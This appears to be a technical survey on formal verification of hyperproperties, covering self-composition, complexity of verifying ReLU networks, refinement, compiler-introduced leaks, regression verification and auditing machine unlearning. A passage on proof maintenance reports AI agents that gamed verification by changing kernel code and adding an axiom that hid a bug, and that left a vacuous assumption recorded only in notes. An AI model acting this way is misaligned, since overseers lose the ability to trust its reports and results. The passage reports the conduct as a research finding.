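Testing a pair of runs gives information about that pair. To prove something about all pairs, one can use self-composition, which turns a question about two runs of one system into a question about one run of a larger system. It works as follows for rule B and version 1 of the loan model.

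1. Write the program: $s := 2i - 3d$, then $a := (s \ge 4)$, where $a$ is the decision.
2. Append a copy with every variable renamed: $s' := 2i' - 3d'$, then $a' := (s' \ge 4)$.
3. Assume that $i = i'$ and $d = d'$ at the start, and leave the postcodes $p$ and $p'$ free.
4. Prove that $a = a'$ at the end.

Each run of the combined program contains both applications and both decisions, so Rule B becomes an output predicate, and any method for ordinary predicates applies. The proof is immediate here, because equal incomes and debts give $s = s'$. It fails for version 2, where the same steps give $s - s' = 0.3(p - p')$. The place to look for a counterexample is just below the threshold, where this difference can change the decision. In one counterexample, both applications have income 5.5 and debt 2, but their scores are 3.9 and 4.2.

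A system $S$ satisfies a $k$-safety property exactly when the product $S^k$, whose runs are $k$ runs of $S$ side by side, satisfies a corresponding safety property. Clarkson and Schneider proved this for every $k$, extending a construction that earlier researchers had used for noninterference and other 2-safety properties. Invariants of $S^k$ are therefore enough to prove any $k$-safety property that holds, if one can express and prove the necessary facts about the data.

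Self-composition multiplies the number of states. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states. For a 20-safety property, such as the one Christakis and colleagues wrote for their spacecraft lander, the product of 20 copies of that system would have $10^{60}$ states. Self-composition also doesn't help verify generalized noninterference, because running more copies side by side doesn't show whether a required run is missing.

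For neural networks, Wurm ties the copies together by sharing inputs. To check noninterference for a network $N$ with public input $x_P$ and secret input $x_S$, he defines

$$N_1(x_P, x_S, x'_S) = N(x_P, x_S), \qquad N_2(x_P, x_S, x'_S) = N(x_P, x'_S).$$

The network satisfies noninterference exactly when $N_1$ and $N_2$ compute the same function. A tool that can compare two networks therefore needs a new front end but no new solver to check noninterference.

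### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

No single tool can decide such questions for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The loan rules show why. For any program $q$, we can write a loan program that first runs $q$ and then approves everybody. This loan program breaks rule A if $q$ stops, and satisfies it otherwise because it never approves anyone. A perfect checker for rule A would therefore determine whether $q$ stops, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every program. The same argument works for rule B if the loan program instead runs $q$ and then approves only applicants at postcode 1. Rice's theorem thus applies equally to output predicates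 and operator-defined properties.

The theorem rules out only an algorithm that decides such a property for all programs. It is still possible to prove a property of one particular program, as the developers of seL4 did, or to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A property can also be decidable for a restricted class of programs. For example, a feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, always stops, so the construction with $q$ can't be used. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of how a program runs. One can find out whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps.

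Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a decision procedure for networks of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $y = \max(0, z)$, which one can write as a formula:

$$(z \le 0 \wedge y = 0) \,\vee\, (z > 0 \wedge y = z).$$

Together, the formulas for all the units describe the network exactly, using only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. An algorithm can decide whether any sentence in this language is true, so it can decide any property of the network that can be written in the language, even if the property mentions several networks or puts "for all" inside "there exists". One of Bollig's examples, like rule B, requires the same loan decision for any two applicants who agree on all the non-sensitive features.

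This result depends on the type of network. For a set of smoother units that includes sigmoid and tanh, Bollig shows that the question is equivalent to a problem of Tarski's about real numbers with exponentials, whose decidability he gives as unknown. For recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a state, it is undecidable even whether any input sequence gets a score of at least ½. This is because the sequences can be of any length and the state can hold numbers with unlimited precision. On a real computer, the state has a fixed number of bits, so the question is decidable in principle.

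A network that reads 28-by-28 greyscale images with 256 levels per pixel has about $10^{1888}$ possible inputs, so testing them all is possible in principle but not in practice.

### How hard it is to verify a network

The basic verification question for a ReLU network is whether every input in a given region leads to a permitted output. This question is co-NP-complete. Being in co-NP means that whenever the answer is no, there is short evidence of it that can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is a list of which units are on (have $z > 0$) at some counterexample. With the list fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can find a violating input. The difficulty is that $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any co-NP-complete problem.

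The proof of hardness turns logical formulas into networks. Take a formula made of clauses such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or $X_3$", and represent true as 1 and false as 0. Bollig uses the expression

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3),$$

which is 0 if all three parts of a clause are false and 1 otherwise. Adding these up gives a network that counts satisfied clauses. Asking whether its output can reach the total number of clauses amounts to asking whether the formula is satisfiable, a standard hard problem. (A few more units force the inputs to be 0 or 1.)

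Wurm adapts this argument to monotonicity. From the formula he builds a network $g(z)$ that is never negative, and that is zero everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. He then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $\text{ReLU}(g(z) - t)$. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the output is always 0, so it never falls as $t$ rises. If $g$ is positive somewhere, raising $t$ from 0 lowers the output there. A monotonicity checker could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Wurm classified monotonicity for ReLU networks in a 2025 paper, and the 2026 paper gives the same classification for noninterference and counterfactual fairness.

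He concludes that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. The two problems are in the same complexity class, but that tells us little about how long each takes to solve. A network with 50 units has up to $2^{50}$ on-off patterns, and two copies of it have up to $2^{100}$. Solvers avoid trying most patterns, so these numbers don't predict how long a check takes. Still, a solver that can barely handle one copy of a network may well fail on two.

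Other questions about networks range from easy to undecidable, according to Bollig and Wurm:

| Question | Type of network | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output permitted for every input in a region? | linear units only | polynomial time |
| The same question | ReLU | co-NP-complete |
| Does the network satisfy monotonicity, noninterference or counterfactual fairness? | ReLU | co-NP-complete |
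| Is there a backdoor trigger, with finitely many values per pixel? | ReLU | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Is the output permitted for every input and for all weights within given tolerances? | ReLU | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Does any input sequence score at least ½? | recurrent | undecidable |

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems in which one guesses something, such as a trigger, and then solves a co-NP problem to check the guess. Wurm points out that, unless a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is false, no method that makes only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier can decide whether a trigger exists. So VNN-LIB 2.0's inability to express backdoors in a single query reflects the problem's complexity as well as a gap in the format's syntax.

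The result about weights is the most discouraging for anyone who wants one exact proof to cover a model's future versions. A network of linear units is easy to verify when its weights are fixed. If the weights can vary, an unknown weight multiplies an unknown value from the previous layer, and the problem is no longer linear. Finding weights that cause a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and tighter tolerances don't make it easier. The hardness proof requires weights that the network uses in more than one place, as image networks often do. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight is used only once. Approximate methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer also remain possible.

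*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) considers networks whose weights come from an arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. Deciding whether such a network can violate its specification is NP-complete, as it is with exact weights, even if the specification refers to individual bits. (Deciding whether no violation exists is therefore co-NP-complete.) An earlier result shows that checking a bit-level specification is PSPACE-hard if the network has exact weights but a machine evaluates it in a given finite-width arithmetic. Most researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

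### Proof and sampling

A simulation checks a property only in the situations that someone chose to simulate, while a proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated ranges. One system to which this applies is ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes as a network that models an aircraft controller. The network uses five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion to choose one of five pieces of advice. One required property is that it doesn't advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

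When a proof is out of reach, random testing can still bound how often a system fails. Suppose that each run independently fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 3{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$,

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.0497.$$

A system that fails on more than 0.1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in that many runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the bound after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million such runs.

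To test rule B, the tester draws an applicant at random, asks for a decision at both postcodes, and counts a failure if the pair of decisions differs. A single failure proves that the system violates the rule. If incomes and debts are spread evenly over the permitted range, version 2 fails for about 0.79% of applicants. A test of 100 pairs would then find no failures about 45% of the time, while a test of 3,000 pairs would find about 24 on average.

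Real applicants aren't spread evenly. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the bank's applicants is close enough to the threshold for the postcode to matter. Then version 2 has a 74% chance of passing a test of 3,000 pairs. If it passes, the bank can correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%, even though rule B is false. If the bank later opens a branch where 2% of applicants are that close to the threshold, the failure rate there will be 2%, with no change to the model.

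The new branch would not affect a proof of rule B for all permitted incomes and debts. Many proofs about image networks are less general. No one has a precise definition of the images a network will receive in use, so, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains, specifications commonly cover a small region around each training image. Such a proof rules out every violation inside those regions but does not cover new photographs outside them. Random testing on new photographs estimates how often the network fails on typical ones, but it can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker could find.

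The 0.1% bound also holds only for the version tested. If the bank retrains the model, the 3,000 successes count only for the old version, and the tester has to start again from zero. Each new release tested this way adds another chance of up to 5% of passing a model whose failure rate exceeds 0.1%.

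## Which properties survive when one version replaces another?

A tester has to start again after every update, but a proof sometimes carries over to the new version with no further work. The simplest case is refinement, in which every possible run of the new version was also a possible run of the old one. Suppose the bank's software may send a decision letter on any of the 30 days after an application arrives, and a new release always sends it on the first day. The new release is a refinement because the old one could also have sent every letter on the first day.

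Let $T$ be the runs of the old version, $T'$ the runs of the new one, and $P$ a trace property that the old version satisfies. Then

$$T' \subseteq T \quad\text{and}\quad T \subseteq P, \quad\text{so}\quad T' \subseteq P.$$

If the bank has proved that every letter goes out within 30 days, the proof also covers the new release. The same argument applies to safety and liveness properties.

Software designers rely on this when they work in steps. They start with a specification that leaves many choices open, prove what matters about it, and then remove choices until a computer can run the result. Mantel (2001) points out in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* that a property that refinement doesn't preserve has to be investigated from scratch at every step, which is usually too much work.

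### A secure system with an insecure refinement

Refinement adds no behaviour, but it can still break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system $\pi$ that holds a secret bit $h$ and freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or $h$. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. With each run written as a pair (secret, output), the system and one of its refinements are

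$$\pi = \{(0,0),\,(0,1),\,(1,0),\,(1,1)\}, \qquad \pi' = \{(0,0),\,(1,1)\}.$$

The system $\pi$ satisfies the policy because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Its refinement $\pi'$ lacks the two runs in which the output differs from the secret $h$. Without them, the output is always $h$, so anyone who sees it knows the secret.

Mantel shows how an ordinary design decision can do the same. His example has two public events, $a$ and $b$, and a secret event $s$. Each can occur at most once, and they can occur in any order. A designer then decides that $b$ may occur only after $a$ or $s$. A user who sees $b$ without having seen $a$ now knows that $s$ has occurred.

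### Which hyperproperties are safe

Refinement always preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a system satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every system whose runs are a subset of its runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all safety hyperproperties belong to this class. If a new version violates a safety hyperproperty, finitely many of its partial runs are enough to show the violation, whatever else the system does. Since these are also partial runs of the old version, the old version violated the hyperproperty too.

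Refinement therefore preserves Rule B, monotonicity and observational determinism. It can break generalized noninterference by removing a run that the property requires, and it can break the limit on the overall mean response time by removing the fast runs and keeping the slow ones.

Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, show how to tell from the formula alone whether refinement is guaranteed to preserve a hyperproperty. If every quantifier over runs is "for all", refinement preserves it, because removing runs leaves fewer cases to check. If the formula also contains a "there exists", a refinement may remove the run that has to exist, so preservation is guaranteed in general only when the new version has exactly the same runs as the old one. A particular refinement may still preserve such a hyperproperty. For example, the system that always outputs 0 is also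 a refinement of $\pi$, and it leaks nothing.

When a for-all-exists hyperproperty doesn't carry over to the new version, one can try to prove it again. Lamport and Schneider showed that such properties can be proved with the existing tools for TLA, a logic that engineers have used for two decades to check high-level designs. The user supplies a rule for constructing the required run from the given ones, and the tools check that the rule always produces a run of the system.

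### Refinements that keep secrets

Mantel's remedy is to adjust the refinement. His operators take three inputs: the system, the events that the designer wants to disable in particular states, and a relation from the original security proof that records which states look alike to a public user. In his example, the designer wants to disable $b$ at the start. But the start looks the same to the user as the state after $s$, where $b$ would still be possible. One operator restores security by disabling $b$ in that state too, so that it can occur only after $a$, and another does so by leaving $b$ enabled in both states. The security proof then carries over, although the resulting system differs somewhat from the one the designer asked for.

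Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, instead changes the definition of refinement. His shadow semantics keeps track of a visible variable $v$, a hidden variable $h$, and a set $H$ called the shadow. The shadow contains every value of $h$ that an attacker who has watched the run must still consider possible. A new version refines the old one if, for every final result $(v, h, H')$ of the new version, the old version could have produced some $(v, h, H)$ with

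$$H \subseteq H'.$$

The attacker may therefore learn less from the new version than from the old one, but never more.

Whether the version that always outputs $h$ is a refinement of $\pi$ depends on whether the attacker can see how $\pi$ makes its choice. If the choice is a single hidden step, an attacker who sees the output 0 must still consider both values of $h$ possible, so the shadow is $\{0,1\}$. The version that always outputs $h$ has the shadow $\{0\}$ after the same output, so it is not a refinement. If the choice is a visible branch in the program, $\pi$ already reveals $h$ whenever it takes the branch that outputs $h$, so the version that always takes this branch is a valid refinement. Morgan lets attackers see branches to keep the usual laws for transforming programs, some of which would otherwise turn a secure program into an insecure one.

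A later paper, *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021), handles refinements that also change how a system represents its data. It requires that a refinement give an observer no knowledge that the original model didn't already make available. Because of this generality, guarantees for two pieces of a program no longer combine automatically when one runs after the other, so the paper adds conditions that link the pieces.

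Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* preserves every hyperproperty by treating a specification as a set of acceptable programs. Refining the specification means choosing a subset, so every remaining program still meets the original requirements. This is useful for developing a program from a specification, but less useful for updating a finished program, because a finished program is a set with one member and has no smaller non-empty subset. To replace it, developers have to go back to a specification that the old program satisfies and prove that the new one satisfies it too.

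### How a correct compiler can leak a secret

Compiling a program also replaces one version with another. In *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019) describe a program that reads a secret key into a variable `x`, uses it, sets `x` to 0, then continues running. If nothing reads `x` afterwards, setting it to 0 doesn't affect the program's outputs, so a common optimisation called dead-store elimination removes that step. The key then stays in memory, where an attacker may be able to find it.

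The optimisation is correct in the usual sense because it preserves the relation between the program's inputs and outputs, and therefore any hyperproperty of that relation. The broken property concerns memory contents, which the input-output semantics leaves out. If each run also recorded memory contents, the compiled program would have runs that the source program lacks, so it wouldn't be a refinement.

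Lamport and Schneider discuss the general problem of refining an abstract system into a more detailed, concrete one, such as a screen of characters into a screen of pixels. A hyperproperty of the abstract system has to be restated for the concrete one, and the obvious translation may be useless. The secret and public variables may account for everything in the abstract system but not in the concrete one.

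Cryptographic software has this problem with timing. Programmers try to write constant-time code, in which neither the branches taken nor the memory addresses used depend on the key. For example, to choose between $x$ and $y$ according to a secret bit, they avoid an if-statement and compute `(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)`, where the mask is all ones or all zeros. But a compiler may recognise this arithmetic and replace it with a branch. The constant-time property is a 2-safety property, because two runs with different keys and different branches are enough to refute it, and it therefore survives refinement. But an ordinary compiler only has to preserve outputs, so this doesn't protect the compiled code.

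In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) examined how common the problem is by compiling eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, with many versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM. They ran 44,604 experiments, each comparing several runs of one compiled cryptographic function with different keys. They found that the compiler had introduced secret-dependent operations on every architecture, with both compilers and at every optimisation level. Some were in code whose developers had formally verified that the source contained none. Not all of these operations are exploitable, and the experiments could have missed others. Even so, a compiler upgrade has to count as an update, since it can remove a security property from a program whose source code hasn't changed.

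Namjoshi and Tabajara consider it infeasible to verify all of GCC or LLVM, so they propose checking each compilation separately. The compiler produces a witness, a relation between the states of the compiled program and the source program. A separate checker uses the witness to confirm that any violation of the property in the compiled program would match a violation in the source. If the witness is wrong, the check fails, so nobody has to trust the compiler. For properties with only "for all" quantifiers, one relation between groups of runs is enough. If a property adds a "there exists" quantifier, each program must also be able to match the other's steps on the same inputs. This two-way requirement resembles Lamport and Schneider's condition that the two versions be equivalent.

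An attacker may also supply code that runs alongside the program. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) defines a stricter standard for this case, called robust hyperproperty preservation. Write $C[P]$ for a program $P$ linked with other code $C$, and $P{\downarrow}$ for the compiled version of $P$. The standard requires, for every program $P$ and hyperproperty $H$,

$$\big(\forall C_S.\; \text{Behav}(C_S[P]) \in H\big) \implies \big(\forall C_T.\; \text{Behav}(C_T[P{\downarrow}]) \in H\big),$$

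where $C_S$ ranges over code in the source language and $C_T$ over code in the compiler's output language. So whatever the program guarantees against attackers who write source code, the compiled program must guarantee against attackers who write machine code.

### Why retraining isn't refinement

Refinement removes choices, but a deterministic model $f$ has none because it gives one output per input. Its runs are the pairs $(x, f(x))$, so if every run of a retrained model $f'$ is also a run of $f$, then $f'(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$. A retrained model that changes even one output is therefore not a refinement of the old one.

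This means that a retrained model doesn't inherit even output predicates. Versions 1 and 2 of the loan model both satisfy rule A, but each needed its own proof. Suppose the bank retrains again and gets

$$\text{version 3: } 2.1i - 3d.$$

The income coefficient is only 0.1 higher than in version 1, but an applicant with income 1.95 and no debt now scores 4.095 and gets a loan, which breaks rule A.

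It saves no work to treat each model instead as a refinement of a looser specification, such as "refuse anyone with income below 2, and decide the other cases either way". Proving that a model refines this specification is the same task as proving rule A for that model. Versions 1 and 2 refine it and version 3 doesn't.

An update that only withholds answers is an exception. Suppose the bank adds a filter that sends some applications to a human instead of to version 1. The answers the model still gives are a subset of its old ones, so they still satisfy both rules. But if the filter uses the postcode, the system as a whole may treat two applicants who differ only in postcode differently, sending one to a human and the other to the model.

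### Proving that a patch changes only what it should

Most software patches aren't refinements either, because they are supposed to change something. They also go wrong fairly often. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, cite a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were themselves incorrect. Regression verification is the attempt to prove that a new version agrees with the old one wherever it should. There are three common standards of agreement:

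- Full equivalence: the versions stop on the same inputs and give the same outputs everywhere.
- Partial equivalence: they give the same outputs on every input for which the old version stops.
- Conditional equivalence: they give the same outputs on every input for which the old version satisfied a chosen property $\phi$.

A new version that is fully equivalent to the old one keeps every property of its input-output behaviour, including hyperproperties, but it also keeps the bugs. Conditional equivalence allows bug fixes, because the new version can differ where the old one was wrong.

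That freedom can break an operator-defined property. Suppose a programmer repairs version 3 of the loan model by adding a check that refuses incomes below 2, but by mistake the check runs only for postcode 1. The patched program agrees with version 3 on every application where version 3 followed rule A, so it passes a test of conditional equivalence with rule A as $\phi$. But version 3 satisfied rule B because it ignored the postcode. The patched program violates rule B, since an applicant with income 1.95 and no debt gets a loan at postcode 0 but not at postcode 1.

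Comparing whole programs is expensive, so Charalambous and colleagues compare one function at a time, and only on the outputs that matter to the code that calls it. In their example, a function shrinks a box by a fixed margin. The old version forgets to reduce the height, and the new version fixes this, but the caller reads only the width. A comparison of all outputs would report the fix itself as a difference. Instead, they replace the old function with a contract, a condition that its outputs satisfy. Here, the contract is that the new width equals the old width minus 2. A verifier then checks two things:

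1. Every output of the old function satisfies the contract.
2. Every output that the contract permits has the same width as the new function's output.

The contract permits the old function's actual output, so that output must have the same width as the new function's output. The contract can leave the height unspecified.

A language model proposes the contracts, and the verifier rejects any that the old function doesn't satisfy, so an incorrect contract can't produce a false proof. On EqBench-C, a collection of program pairs from other researchers, the tool produced no false proofs of equivalence and found nine pairs mislabeled as equivalent. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions stop, so it doesn't rule out a patch that makes the program loop forever.

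Asking for more complete contracts seems to gain little. Charalambous and colleagues used three language models to try to strengthen each contract beyond what the caller needed. Where they could compare the two versions, the strengthened contract was equivalent to the original for 18 of 20, 13 of 15 and 14 of 18 functions.

### Finding the parts of a proof that a change affects

Change-impact analysis starts from an edit and identifies what else it could affect. The tool eVolCheck, for example, compares the text of two versions function by function. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes a method that uses changes in the parse tree, which represents a program's grammatical structure, to determine which verification steps to repeat. The method does not check whether the two versions are equivalent. Other tools trace how data and control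 pass through the program, mark the statements that the edit can influence, and compare the versions only at those statements.

How much work this saves depends on whether the proof is about source code or the compiled program. A one-line edit may affect only a few steps of a proof about source code. A proof about the compiled program is more fragile, because adding one line can move everything after it to a different address, and each proof step that refers to one of those addresses then needs repair.

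### What it costs to repair a proof

Developers of large verified systems have to maintain their proofs for as long as the code keeps changing. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C code. The project took about 25 person-years, including design, implementation and the development of new tools. By 2022, there were more than a million lines of proof, covering more properties and more processor architectures (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*, 2022). Different configurations of the kernel have their own proofs, so one change to the code can affect several proofs (*A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, 2019).

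These totals don't separate updates from new proofs. Until recently, research on AI theorem proving also rarely addressed updates. Li (2025), in *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries*, observed that existing benchmarks mostly tested isolated theorems, and introduced one based on actual changes to a library of proofs. Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, in *Proofs Promptly*, described AI agents that wrote, ported and refactored proofs, but called their account anecdotal.

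*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports how long AI agents took to update proofs after the verified system changed. The agents verified xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, including generated files. The proofs are about the compiled kernel, so even a small source change can break steps in many places. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the source code 26 times and could measure the agents' working time for 25 of these updates. They also measured three updates to the formal model of the processor.

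| Update | Agent time |
|---|---|
| Kernel source: cheapest | 2 minutes |
| Kernel source: median | 35 minutes |
| Kernel source: most expensive | 12.2 hours |
| Processor model: bug fix, along with other changes | 10.9 hours |
| Processor model: different treatment of axioms | 1.7 hours |
| Processor model: separate labels for instruction and data reads | 0.8 hours |

The 25 kernel updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. Re-proving took little time for this system, partly because most of the changes were mechanical and the agents had written scripts to make them. In the kernel update that took longest, the programmers had added a check to the code, so the specification had to change as well, and most of the kernel's addresses had also moved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing specifications was the slowest part of the work overall. When they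 didn't know in advance what a specification should contain, they had to revise it repeatedly, and each attempt took about an hour.

The measurements cover only safety properties of single runs. The xv6 proofs don't establish liveness or noninterference, so they don't show how much work it takes to re-prove an operator-defined property after an update.

The agents also needed supervision, because a proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it is the theorem people wanted. One agent that couldn't prove a function correct changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug. At another point, the crash-recovery theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it didn't apply to any real crash. An agent had recorded this in its notes, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.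 Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, but the meaning of the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions.

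## Which properties belong to the training procedure and not to the trained model?

Anyone who can run the loan model can look for violations of rule A or rule B without knowing how the bank trained it. Other promises are about the training. Suppose a former borrower, Dana, asks the bank to delete her record. The bank can delete her row from its database, but that row also helped determine the model's coefficients. If Dana also wants her record's influence removed from the model, the bank has to unlearn the record, and no one can tell from the coefficients alone whether it has.

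### Exact unlearning

The obvious way to unlearn a record is to delete it and train again from scratch. Exact unlearning also allows faster methods. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the dataset, $D_u$ the records to remove and $\mathcal{U}$ the update that removes them. The update is exact if, for every $D$ and $D_u$,

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_u) \;\sim\; \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_u),$$

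where $\sim$ means that the two random results have the same distribution. This is an operator-defined property whose operator deletes records and retrains.

The definition has two versions. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) compares the distributions of the models, while *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* compares the distributions of the prediction on each input. The second version is weaker, because a model file could satisfy it and still contain a copy of Dana's record in a weight that no prediction uses.

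Suppose the bank's training routine is random and gives one of two income coefficients. With Dana's record in the data, it gives 2 with probability 0.6 and 1.9 with probability 0.4. Without her record, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. An exact update can keep a coefficient of 2 and change a coefficient of 1.9 to 2 with probability ¼. The result is then 1.9 with probability $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$, the same as if the model were retrained without her record. This update leaves the model unchanged 90% of the time.

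For real models nobody knows these probabilities, so exact methods restructure the training instead. SISA, a well-known exact method, splits the dataset into shards, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove Dana's record, the bank retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, this takes about 5% of the work of full retraining. However, the bank must have trained this way from the start, and each model learns from less data.

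Most methods provide only approximate unlearning. An update is $\varepsilon$-certified if the probability of any set of results after the update is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of its probability after retraining, in either direction. If the bank ignored Dana's request, the ratios of these probabilities would be $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and $0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$. Doing nothing therefore achieves $\varepsilon = \ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ for this one record.

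Many guarantees also assume that deletion requests don't depend on the model. As *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* points out, people may be more likely to ask for deletion once they know the model's decision about them.

### The same parameters with and without a record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that nobody can prove unlearning by inspecting a model's parameters, because training can reach the same parameters with or without the record. A typical training step takes a batch of $b$ records and moves the weights by their average gradient:

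$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(w_t, x_i).$$

A batch changes the weights only through the average of its records' gradients. Two records with gradients 0.3 and 0.5 therefore produce the same update as two with gradients 0.1 and 0.7. Large batches often produce nearly the same update, because their averages are usually close to the overall mean. If the gradient of a single record has variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that the average over a batch of $b$ records is more than $\tau$ from the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\tau^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is 1% for batches of 10,000.

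One might also ask the bank for a training log that records the batch used in each step and the weights before and after it. A verifier reruns each step and accepts the log if the result is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the logged weights. The tolerance is necessary because different hardware rounds differently. But the bank could keep the old weights and replace only the batches that contained Dana's record. Thudi and colleagues proved that for every tolerance above zero there are datasets for which such a substitution works. In a small test on images of handwritten digits, they found substitute batches of 1,000 images that reproduced a step with an error of about $10^{-6}$.

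Others have since argued that forged logs are detectable. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries often had errors several orders of magnitude larger than the differences produced by honest reruns. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that data points that can substitute for a given one are rare. Under some regularity conditions, the volume of the set of data points whose gradient is within $\tau$ of a given one is at most on the order of $\tau^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ depends on the model. For linear regression $r = 2$, so with ten features, reducing $\tau$ tenfold makes the bound 10,000 times smaller.

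These replies make it harder to pass off a forged log, especially if the verifier also checks that the batches look like ordinary data. They don't help someone who has only the final weights. In that case, Thudi and colleagues seem right to conclude that the bank can only claim to have run a particular procedure, and that it needs to let outsiders check this.

### What the outputs can establish

Xu and Strohmer respond to the problem by asking what an observer could learn from the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the auditor draws an application from the retained records, and on tails from the retained and removed records mixed in their original proportions. The observer sees only the model's output. The model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if no output changes the observer's odds of heads against tails by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.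 Testing this requires the released model and the original data, but no retrained model.

They then prove that a version of this criterion implies approximate unlearning at the level of outputs. Their bound is on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models on the original mix of data, this distance is at most

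$$\frac{\sqrt{\delta_u} + \sqrt{\delta_r}}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2I} + G.$$

Here $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ measure how far the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models are from the true distribution of outcomes on retained data. $I$ is the mutual information between the output and the coin, which measures how much the output reveals about the toss. $G$ is the distance between the retrained model's outputs on the two sources. With $\delta_u = \delta_r = 0.001$, $I = 0.0005$ and $G = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.09, so the probability of an output could still differ by about nine percentage points.

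Two of these quantities, $\delta_r$ and $G$, describe the retrained model, so an auditor who doesn't have that model has to assume values for them. An auditor also learns little from the criterion about a single record. If Dana's record is one of 10,000, the two sources are almost identical, and $I$ can't exceed about 0.00007 for any model, even one that has memorised her record. The result is more useful for removing a large group.

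Output checks are also weak because the provider controls the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider could satisfy existing output checks about 97% of the time while the model's internal representations of the data stayed the same. They propose comparing these representations before and after the update, with retained records as a control. In their experiments, this gave the right answer in roughly 95% to 99% of cases. Passing this test is evidence that something specific to the removed records changed inside the model, but it doesn't establish that the new model has the distribution that retraining would give.

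### Auditing a procedure by running it many times

An auditor who can run the procedure repeatedly can test the distribution directly. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) designed such an audit in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In each run, the auditor chooses half of a set of candidate batches at random, trains on them together with the retained data, and then has the procedure unlearn them. The auditor looks only at the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in the training data, abstaining when uncertain. If unlearning is perfect, about half of the guesses will be right. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

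Consider the case where one of two candidate batches was in the data. If the unlearned model is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the retrained model whichever batch it was, the two possibilities are within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. So no auditor can identify the batch with odds better than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ to 1. An auditor who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19 \approx 1.47$, ignoring sampling error.

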